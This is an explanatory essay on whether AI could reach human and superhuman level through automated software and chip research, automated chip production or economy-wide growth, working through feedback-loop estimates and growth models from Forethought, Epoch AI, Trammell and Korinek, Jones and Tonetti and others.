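# Could AI reach human and superhuman level through growth of the whole economy, or would automating chip production be enough?

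## The two routes and how they differ

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI doing the work of improving AI. Most writing on the subject is about software, where AI systems invent better training methods, which then produce better AI systems. But AI also needs chips, and people have to design them, build the factories that make them, generate the electricity that runs them and raise the money. If AI and robots took over that work as well, computing power could grow much faster than human labour now allows, and AI might keep improving even without new ideas in software.

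The two routes differ in how much of the economy AI would have to automate. It may be enough to automate the chip factories and their direct suppliers while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace, which is the chip-only route. On the economy-wide route, AI labour expands the whole economy at once, including power stations, mines, building firms and machine makers, and AI's computing supply grows with it. Either route could matter on the way to human-level AI, meaning AI that does virtually all cognitive work as well as skilled human professionals. Either could also matter later, on the way to superhuman AI, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

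### Effective compute

Comparing a better algorithm with a new factory takes a common unit. Researchers mostly use effective compute: the amount of computation that goes into AI, multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The amount of computation depends in turn on how good the chips are and how many of them there are, so the whole thing is a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × chip quality × number of chips

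On this measure, doubling any factor counts as much as doubling any other. Programmers who halve the computation needed to train a given model contribute as much as a manufacturer who doubles the number of chips.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, estimates that effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. Computation was growing about 4.2-fold a year, and software was getting about three times as much out of the same computation each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer estimates, in which total AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and software efficiency at the frontier grows between 2.5-fold and tenfold, depending on how much of the process one counts. So tenfold a year still looks about right for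 effective compute, or a little low.

The resulting gain in ability is harder to estimate. Davidson and colleagues use a rule of thumb from recent years, that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced a jump in ability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to GPT-4.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven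 feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that Turing had hinted at something similar in 1950, when he remarked that a machine might help to make up its own programs.

The word "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a machine can keep improving itself and still slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if a scarce input, such as chips for experiments, holds back the rest of the work. They attempt a rough measurement using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate on its own if a one-point gain on the index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. The figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising.

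Good's argument also starts with a machine that is already superhuman, so it doesn't explain how AI would reach human level. The argument is about design, and a machine that designs a better chip still needs a factory to make it.

### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues divide the ways AI can speed up AI progress into three loops, though they admit the division is somewhat arbitrary. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design that people now do at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes chip-printing machines). In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, the extra chips train better AI, and the better AI designs better robots. A full-stack intelligence explosion occurs when all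 three loops run together and AI progress becomes very fast.

Their rough figures for each loop are these.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | – | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adopt new technology and print new chips | 65% | 75% | About 6 |
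| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% | About 5 on Earth, 9 more with all the sun's energy |

The delays are averages over very different jobs. Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less than three months. A new chip design can go to print within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of chips takes longer. Nvidia's AI chip revenues had been doubling about every twelve months, which suggests that printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives more extreme examples. Improving a scaffold, the code around a model that lets it act as an agent, can take seconds, while designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, takes decades.

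Ord treats the time it takes to go round a feedback loop once as crucial. In the standard equations, growth that accelerates strongly enough reaches infinity at a finite date, but these equations assume that each gain feeds back instantly. If every trip round the loop takes some minimum time, growth can still be extremely steep, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per trip. If each trip also multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles into a fast but steady exponential. The delay is a severe handicap for factories. If one trip round the chip production loop takes three years, the loop would have to multiply effective compute a thousandfold per trip to match tenfold yearly growth by itself.

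Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software first, chip technology next and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the data they need and observe their own staff at work. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialists, mostly at other companies, who pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production needs robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Events since then fit this order, at least for software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

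Factories would also get the smallest initial boost, according to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025). New ones take years to build, and by the time robots can build them, the number of chips that train AI may already be growing very fast because companies are moving a larger share of existing chips into AI training. That source of growth ends when the share reaches 100%. According to the same note, however, a strong software loop could produce AI good enough to shorten the delays in chipmaking, so the later loops might start much more abruptly than the present pace of construction suggests.

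### Would the loops speed up, and how far could they run?

Automating a loop with AI initially speeds up progress. Progress then keeps accelerating if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because each doubling takes less time than the last. It slows again if output less than doubles.

For software, estimates fall on both sides of the threshold of one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of research input, so the odds are about even. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates from the research group Epoch AI of 0.8 to 3.5 doublings, and their own adjusted figure is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chip technology has a better record. Davidson and colleagues give about five doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of hardware research, while 80,000 Hours gets about two and a half from a semiconductor productivity series. Both figures are above the threshold, but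 they reflect spending and equipment as well as the thinking that AI would take over in this loop, and the returns will shrink as chips approach physical limits.

Chip production gets the best odds of accelerating growth because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That alone would keep the growth rate roughly constant, so any improvement in the robots would make growth speed up. Scarce minerals could prevent this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

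These odds apply only after full automation, and they leave out regulation and war. They also cover whether progress would accelerate, rather than how fast it would be. A loop that is almost certain to accelerate eventually can still start so slowly that for years nobody would call it an explosion. Factories are the most likely example. AI could also make progress ten times faster and hold it there, with no further acceleration, and most people would still call that explosive.

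The estimates of how much room remains for improvement are rougher still. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, gets the software figure by comparing AI with people. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations, and the note assumes that a future model would need 10^29, so matching the brain's efficiency would account for five orders of magnitude. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add four to ten more, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The current web edition of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also gives 12, while the PDF edition gives 13, a small difference given the uncertainty of three orders of magnitude either way.

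Forethought measures chip technology in operations per joule. Today's kind of chip could improve by about two orders of magnitude, and about six remain before Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Computers that avoid erasing bits could conceivably go further. Energy sets the limit on chip production. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in the note's estimate. Raising that share to 10–30% gives a factor of 100, and capturing far more sunlight on Earth gives another factor of about 3,000. Together these give about five orders of magnitude.

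By the rule of thumb above, the five orders of magnitude gained by covering much of the planet with solar panels would be a modest improvement, equal to a little under two GPT-sized jumps. Most of the estimated room for improvement is in software and better chips, so more factories would help AI most if they also made much better chips.

### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Davidson and colleagues draw three scenarios from these loops. In the rapid scenario, software alone adds six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking, and the hardware loops take over before progress noticeably slows. In the bumpy scenario, the software loop produces a limited burst of progress and then slows, and fast progress resumes only when the hardware loops strengthen. In the gradual scenario, progress starts slowly, with no early burst, and speeds up as AI and robots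 take over chipmaking.

The economy-wide route matters most in the gradual and bumpy cases, where AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and substantial industrial expansion. Davidson and colleagues note that strategists have given these cases relatively little thought. In the rapid case, new factories arrive too late to cause the jump to superhuman AI. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes a similar split among people who study the question. One camp expects a software-led explosion lasting three to twelve months, with industry following. The other, mostly economists, expects progress to come mainly from chips and robots over five to twenty years.

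The scenarios also differ in who would hold power. A software explosion would favour the owners of existing chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States and possibly at a single company. An explosion that also needed new chip technology would give some influence to chipmaking countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely, to the owners of mines, building firms and power plants in many countries, with China and the Gulf states well placed because they can expand industry quickly.

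### Where the chip-only route ends

On paper the routes are easy to tell apart. On the chip-only route, robots and AI run the chip factories and the firms that supply them directly, and everything else carries on as before. AI can then claim a larger share of the world's electricity, machinery and savings, but the totals grow at their ordinary pace. On the economy-wide route the totals grow faster too. Forethought's energy sum shows what the difference could be worth. The factor of 100 comes from a larger share of today's electricity, so the chip-only route could in principle reach it. The factor of 3,000 needs an enormous expansion of the energy supply. (Some of the hundredfold has presumably gone already, given how fast the chip stock has grown since.)

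The boundary between the two routes is blurred in practice, even in Forethought's own categories. The chip production loop of Davidson and colleagues already includes mining the raw materials, transporting them and building the factories, and their account of who would control a full-stack explosion adds energy production. They also note that automating the last stage of factory construction brings a shorter delay than automating the machines that make the machines that make ASML's tools. So what the chip-only route covers depends on how far up the supply chain the robots go. Automation may also spread beyond chips, because robots that can build a chip factory, one of the most exacting buildings there is, could presumably build a warehouse or a power station too, and customers would pay for that work.

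The routes differ more clearly in the role of money. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more chips and data, which make AI even more capable. Output can mean one AI company's revenue or a whole country's GDP. The loop is clearly running at the company level. 80,000 Hours cites late-2025 estimates that leading AI companies were increasing their computing power about three- to fourfold a year and their revenues four- to fivefold.

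The loop accelerates by itself only if two responses are strong enough together. Let *a* be the percentage by which output rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and *b* the percentage by which capability rises when training computation and data both rise by 1%. If investment in both keeps pace with output, the loop accelerates once *a* × *b* exceeds 1, even without better algorithms. A single company can have a large *a* because it starts small and can buy more chips without much affecting their price, but an entire economy has neither advantage. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their main calculation.

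### Before human level and after it

The dramatic growth in economists' models depends on human-level AI, so it can't help to produce that AI in the first place. The growth comes from machines that can do everything, including manufacturing themselves. Trammell and Korinek, who review this literature, find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even without automated research, but they are discussing AI that can automate essentially all work, which would already be human-level. The same is true of thousands of narrow systems that each do one job. If together they did every job in the economy, they would do virtually all cognitive work, which is what human-level AI means.

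So any growth that helps to bring about human-level AI has to come from partial automation, where AI does some of the work and people do the rest. An AI company that spends its revenue on chips is a small example. It is much less clear whether partial automation can speed up an entire economy enough to matter, because the jobs that still need people may hold back the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results. In its simulation, only 5% automation outside software produces a mathematical singularity, growth without limit, within six years. But the simulation also fully automates software research, so it assumes AI has already reached expert level in at least that field.

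Going from human level to superhuman is not circular in this way, because even if software progress stalled at human level, the AI could design chips and, with good enough robots, manufacture them. More chips allow larger training runs, longer thinking and more copies working in parallel. Davidson and colleagues add that better and more plentiful hardware tends to open up new software improvements, so the stall might not last. They estimate that chip technology and Earth-based chip production together leave room for about four GPT-sized jumps.

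Four jumps may not be enough, as Ord doubts that effective compute turns into ability so reliably. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. On tasks without a clean check, even unlimited computation might leave an AI short of human performance. A much larger economy could then support billions of human-level AI workers without producing a single system better than the best humans at nearly everything. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a workforce might still outperform people, since its members could think faster, copy themselves and share what each one learned.

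## Growth models of a fully automated economy

Growth theory treats AI labour as special because a country that saves more can buy more factories, roads, offices and research, but not more human workers. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that can't readily grow in line with the economy. (Technology grows too, but research takes people.) Machines that did people's work would remove this limit, because part of each year's output could be spent on chips and robots to do more work the next year.

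Output and population used to drive each other's growth. More food supported more people, who found more ways to produce food. Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) cites a model of this feedback loop by the economist Michael Kremer, which accounts for a million years of accelerating population growth. Modern populations no longer grow in proportion to output. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), growth in the leading economies therefore settled at a steady rate, at which a rising number of researchers just offset the diminishing returns to research. AI could restart the loop if higher output went into building more machines that do the work of people.

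### Growth from reinvestment

In the simplest model of an automated economy, one kind of machine makes everything, including more machines. The economy then grows at this rate:

growth = savings rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

The capital that an economy adds each year, as a fraction of its existing capital, equals the savings rate times output per unit of capital. The depreciation rate is the fraction that wears out each year. Trammell and Korinek write this as K̇ = *sAK* − *dK*, where *K* is the capital stock, K̇ its yearly change, *s* the savings rate and *d* the depreciation rate. *A* is output per unit of capital, which they interpret as the number of machines a machine can build in a year.

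Suppose an economy saves 50% of its output. Its capital is worth two years' output, so each unit of capital produces half its own value in a year, and 6% of the capital wears out annually. The economy then grows at 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.19, or 19% a year, and doubles in about 3.6 years. At a savings rate of 25%, growth drops to 6.5% and doubling takes nearly eleven years. If the economy reinvested all its output, growth would reach 44%, the maximum self-reproduction rate under these assumptions.

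An economy that still needs workers can't sustain this growth. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by only 26%, so each unit of capital produces less. If savings and depreciation rates stay the same, the growth of capital falls from 19% to about 10% after one doubling, 4% after two and almost nothing after three. Rich countries keep growing only because technology makes their workers about 2% more productive each year. If machines can replace the workers, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and growth stays at 19%.

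Automating production alone therefore gives fast but steady growth, as long as technology stands still. If human researchers kept improving the machines, so that *A* rose by 1% a year, the growth rate would rise from 19% to nearly 22% over ten years. That is faster than exponential growth, but for the first decade it would be hard to distinguish from growth at a steady rate.

A savings rate of 50% is high by present standards, and nobody knows how much people would save in a fully automated economy. Trammell and Korinek point out that high returns on capital could raise or lower saving. Income would also shift from people who live on wages to people who live on capital, who currently save more.

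### How much of the economy machines must run

Trammell and Korinek's condition is that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, rises above 1. The formula therefore doesn't require full automation or machines that are perfect replacements for people. The elasticity today is probably at or below 1, in which case the scarcer of capital and labour limits output.

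The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, whose work Trammell and Korinek discuss, showed that rapid growth can come from capital that reproduces itself, even if people still make part of what consumers buy. The machine-making industries then grow at *sA* − *d*, whatever happens in restaurants and nursing homes, though consumption may grow much more slowly. AI's computing supply depends on the machine-making industries, since chips, power stations and the equipment that makes them are all capital goods. The economy-wide route could therefore work in principle even if a large service sector still employed people.

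Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, logistics and science, while hospitality, crafts and academic economics may turn out to be supplementary. He shows that an economy with enough computing power eventually automates all the bottlenecks but may leave some supplementary work to people permanently. His definition of artificial general intelligence is broader than human-level AI because it includes physical work done by computer-controlled machines.

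Land and minerals are a more plausible limit on growth than human waiters, because investment can't add to the planet's supply of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If other inputs can partly substitute for resources, so that this share stays constant, long-run growth in an automated economy equals the growth rate of technology divided by the resource share. At a 5% share, technology that improves by 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy where labour is the fixed input. Growth would eventually stop if technology stopped improving. And if nothing can substitute for energy or some mineral, the economy could eventually grow only as fast as it learned to use that input more efficiently.

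### Automating research as well

Machines that also do the research could make technology improve faster and faster. The standard equation for this is

growth of technology = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^−β

*R* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because two teams working at once partly duplicate each other and some experiments have to wait for others. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate of about 1/3 for this ratio from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so research effort must grow about 3% a year to keep technology growing 1% a year.

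If *R* rises in step with *A*, because better technology pays for more automated researchers, the equation becomes

growth of technology = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

and growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.5. With a ratio of 1/3, β is 1.5, and the growth rate halves every time technology doubles. Semiconductors have done far better, with a ratio of about 5. There β would be 0.1, and growth would speed up by about a third with each doubling.

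The economy-wide ratio of 1/3 fails this test, so automating research alone has a small long-run effect in these models. If people still do the rest of the work, growth in output per person rises from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. There would be a burst of faster growth before the economy settled at that rate. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for the virtual researchers to invent machines that automate production too.

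Once they did, each improvement in technology would raise output, the extra output would pay for more capital, and that capital would raise output again. Let α be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If capital can do all the research, growth accelerates when

λ / (1 − α) > β

Today α is about 1/3, but if λ/β is 1/3, α would have to exceed 2/3. The review also includes a higher estimate of λ/β, 3/5, from Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, which would lower the threshold for α to 0.4. They argue that returns to research look poor partly because the average researcher has become less able as the profession has grown. AI companies could avoid this problem by running copies of their best model. If machines do all production, α is 1, and any positive return to research is enough.

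Other growth models predict no acceleration at all. If some research has to happen in sequence, a billion virtual scientists may be little faster than a million. Inventions could also come so fast that companies have no reason to fund them, because a company profits from a better process only until the next invention replaces it. Trammell and Korinek mention a model of this kind, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which partly automating research slows growth.

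### A model with several kinds of research

The models so far treat technology as having a single rate of return, although research on chips has had returns about fifteen times the average. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) therefore model sectors separately. In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, so better software helps to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers in every field. They call this the technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, higher output funds more research and more chips to train and run AI. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

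In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues restate the condition as a requirement that a dollar spent on running AI eventually produce more than a dollar of output. To check whether it holds, they need only today's labour share of income, the returns to research in each technology sector and the share of tasks AI performs in each sector.

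By their estimates, AI performing 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

A rough calculation, much simpler than the full model, shows how the threshold can be so low. Suppose AI performs a share *f* of the tasks everywhere. The size of the AI workforce is software efficiency × chip quality × spending on chips, and spending on chips is a fixed share of output. If this workforce grows by 1%, research effort rises by *f*% in every field. With returns of 5, chip quality eventually improves by 5*f*%. With returns of 1.2, the central estimate given earlier, software efficiency improves by 1.2*f*%. Output rises by about 1.5*f*%, and so does spending on chips. Two-thirds of the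 rise in output comes from the extra workers and the capital they use, and the rest from better general technology. Together, the gains in software, chip quality and spending increase the workforce by a further 7.7*f*%. If this is more than the original 1%, each round of growth is bigger than the one before, so the threshold for *f* is 1/7.7, or 13%.

The same sum gives the threshold with some of the loops switched off.

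| What improves or grows when the AI workforce grows | Share of tasks AI must perform everywhere |
|---|---|
| Output and general technology | 67% |
| Output, general technology and software | 37% |
| Software and chip quality, with spending on chips held constant | 16% |
| All of these | 13% |

The match with the published 13% is partly luck. In the sum, automating chip research counts for five times as much as automating production, but in the full model it counts for ten times as much. The figure of 5 for chips is also doubtful, because it compares chip progress only with the growth of the chip industry's own research staff. If the industry benefited from advances in other fields, the returns to its own research are lower than 5. Using 80,000 Hours' figure of 2.5 instead raises the overall threshold from 13% to 19%.

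The six-year singularity mentioned earlier comes from a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI fully automates software research and takes over 5% of tasks in other sectors. Software research alone needs returns above 1 to keep accelerating. By a rough calculation, the 5% automation elsewhere lowers that requirement to about 0.7, so even Epoch AI's lowest estimate for software, 0.8, would be high enough.

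The paper presents the six-year figure as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration. It adds that if the loops are only just strong enough to make output take off, the takeoff may take many decades. An economy could therefore pass the 13% mark with little noticeable change.

The low thresholds also depend on how tasks combine. In the main model, a 1% increase in the work done by AI always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human work becomes relative to it, so no task becomes a bottleneck. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that growth accelerates remarkably slowly once bottlenecks are included. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

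### What the economic loop adds

In the rough calculation, the economic loop adds little. Letting output and chip spending grow lowers the threshold from 16% to 13%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about returns to chip research. The loop matters more with the lower estimate for chips, where it lowers the threshold from 27% to 19%. Either way, a government or company that wanted faster AI progress would gain far more from automating chip research than from automating a random part of the economy.

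But a threshold for accelerating growth doesn't account for where the chips come from. Restrepo's model has no economic loop, because computing power grows at a fixed rate set outside the model, regardless of output or chip research. Even when AI does all essential production and all scientific work, growth does not explode. Output grows at the growth rate of computing power multiplied by (1 + 1/β). If β is 3, which matches the economy-wide estimate above, and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year. Restrepo concludes that a growth explosion would require computing power itself to explode. Trammell and Korinek reach the opposite result for full automation, largely because the economy in their model uses its output to build more machines.

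If only chip production is automated, the chip industry can still outgrow the rest of the economy for a while by taking a larger share of existing output. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information processing equipment in 2024 at $0.5 trillion, out of a GDP of $29 trillion. If that spending doubled every year while the rest of the economy grew normally, it would pass a fifth of GDP in under four years. The growth rate of the whole economy would have little effect on AI during those years, but it would matter a great deal afterwards because the share can't keep doubling.

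Automating the chip factories doesn't remove this ceiling. The reinvestment formula works for any group of industries that makes everything it uses, but chip factories depend on other industries for electricity, chemicals, steel and precision machinery. If people still make those things at the usual pace, the chip industry must either outbid other customers or wait. If robots take over the suppliers, and then the suppliers' suppliers, the group can grow at its own rate of reinvestment. By then it includes most of heavy industry, so this route differs from the economy-wide one mainly in leaving out consumer services.

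The economic loop may also supply experience, which chip factories can't make. Trammell and Korinek suggest that a large number of virtual Einsteins might eventually run short of real-world information about what goes wrong in hospitals, on building sites and in shops. That information grows with economic activity rather than with computing power. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar idea, in which data widens the range of tasks machines can do. In this model, data alone gives only finite growth, as does accumulating capital such as robots and data centres, but the two together can give runaway growth.

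This is relevant to the period before human-level AI because growth itself causes some of the automation in that model, so the process can begin before anyone invents an AI that can do every job. However, it is unclear how much useful data an extra unit of output provides, since a million more deliveries along the same streets may teach a robot very little.

### What the equations leave open

These models mostly describe growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticises the 2026 model on this point, because *A* measures how efficiently AI uses computation, so the explosion is in the supply of labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, that population stays fixed, and in the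 standard research equation a fixed population can't sustain exponential progress. More chips could increase the population instead, but the equations don't cover whether adding human-level researchers would ever produce a superhuman AI.

Most of these models make the growth of technology depend on a power of its current level, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. Ord shows that other plausible formulas allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. For example, if researchers help one another a little, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, growth is doubly exponential but remains finite at every date. The difference matters less than it sounds, since physical limits would constrain growth in either case, but a predicted date such as "within six years" depends partly on the choice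 of formula.

Economists can use theory to identify which numbers to measure, such as the returns to research, the ease of replacing workers and the share of tasks that AI performs, but not to predict when those numbers will cross a threshold. Trammell and Korinek offer no probabilities, and Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe their result as a statement about what is possible. Epoch AI, however, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

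The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking national accounts for early signs that machines are becoming good enough substitutes for labour to drive growth by themselves. If they are, capital's share of income should rise, information technology should make up a fast-growing part of the capital stock, and growth should speed up. Trammell and Korinek report that his tests, updated to 2025, still show none of these signs. One of them also looked at the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, where self-reproducing capital would presumably appear first, and found no signs there either. They add that a growth explosion that started in research would give almost no warning in such data.

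## Growth models of a partly automated economy

Economists differ enormously over how much a partly automated economy could grow, and so over how much that growth could help pay for human-level AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Using nearly the same model, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that cheaply automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold.

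### The task model

In the task model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened a few rubber seals. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, total output stays limited even when some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

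At an elasticity of 0.5, output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/*x*, where *x* is the amount of each task. If five equally important tasks each have a fifth of the workers and each produce one unit, the average of 1/*x* is 1, so output is 1. If machines then make four of the tasks free and unlimited, 1/*x* falls to zero for those four, so the average falls to 1/5 and output rises to 5.

This assumes that the workers from the four automated tasks stop working. If they all move to the fifth task and do it as well as the people already there, it produces five units instead of one. The average of 1/*x* falls to 1/25, and output rises to 25.

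For any elasticity σ below 1, and any share *f* of tasks that still need people, output is multiplied by

(1/*f*)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay put

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)) if they all move

In the table, the first number in each cell is for workers who stay and the second for workers who move.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
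| 50% | 1.2 / 2.4 | 1.3 / 2.7 | 2 / 4 | 8 / 16 |
| 80% | 1.5 / 7.5 | 2 / 10 | 5 / 25 | 125 / 625 |
| 90% | 1.8 / 18 | 2.7 / 27 | 10 / 100 | 1,000 / 10,000 |

The absurd figures on the right come from treating AI labour as unlimited. If AI instead does ten times as much of each automated task as people used to do, then with 80% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by a factor of 3.6 when workers stay and 8.3 when they move. Erdil and Besiroglu raise the limit on AI labour as an objection to their own argument, and estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. This is a problem for the economy-wide route because the biggest gains in output require a huge supply of chips, which the growth was supposed to provide.

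Even the unlimited version adds only modestly to AI progress. If chips take a constant share of spending, an economy five times as large buys five times as many chips. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, and at that pace a fivefold increase equals about eight months of progress and a 25-fold increase about seventeen months. If the automation took a decade, the resulting higher output would contribute little compared with better software, better chips and the rising share of spending that goes to AI.

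### What automation has done so far

Jones and Tonetti used the task model to work out how much of past American growth came from automation. No official series tracks how many tasks machines have taken over, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list about 150 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each had been over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over roughly 2% of the tasks that people still did each year.

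The United States has therefore already gone slowly through much of the change in the 80% example. Income per person kept growing at close to 2% a year, as it had since 1870, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Jones and Tonetti conclude that automation accounts for most of this growth, even though growth did not speed up. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because the productivity of machines at their tasks has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs.

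If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, with machines improving at the same speed, at least 87% of total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. (Total factor productivity growth is output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for.) The weak links would have limited the gains from better machines on the old tasks. Computers show the same pattern on a smaller scale. They have become vastly more powerful, but their share of national income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

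The 87% is sensitive to its assumptions, though. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of the assumed 0.3. It also relies on ChatGPT's measurement of the rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". If ChatGPT overstated that rate by a factor of two, the machines' advantage of 3.6 points shrinks to almost nothing.

### How slowly output leaves its trend

They then ran the model forward. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and the research improves the machines, which take over more tasks. In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend in the March version. Slides for Jones's May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* put that last figure at about 15%. An earlier version, from January 2026,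 had output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060. Jones and Tonetti's slides from that month based those results on an elasticity of 0.5. An economy 13% larger would add about as much effective compute as three weeks of growth at the recent rate.

In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). This scenario begins with growth of more than 4%, about twice the actual rate, so it is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast. But an economy growing at 10% doubles in about seven years, which could noticeably increase the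 money available to build human-level AI if it hadn't arrived by 2040.

A single ratio separates the two scenarios:

(workers' productivity growth + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / output growth

Growth eventually explodes if the ratio is above 1. In the first scenario, workers improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the elasticity is 0.3, and output grows by 3% a year, including population growth. This makes the ratio almost exactly 1. If machines took over 4% of the remaining tasks each year instead, it would be about 2. Fast enough automation of new tasks can therefore offset weak links, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also found. Even with an elasticity of 0.2, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year would be enough, hardly more than the historical rate.

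The more exact value for the first scenario is 0.95, which implies steady long-run growth of 19% a year, though hardly anyone would notice the acceleration for decades. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which 3% of tasks always need people, which ends in near stagnation, and one in which no tasks do, which ends in explosive growth. The growth paths of these two versions look the same for the first 75 years.

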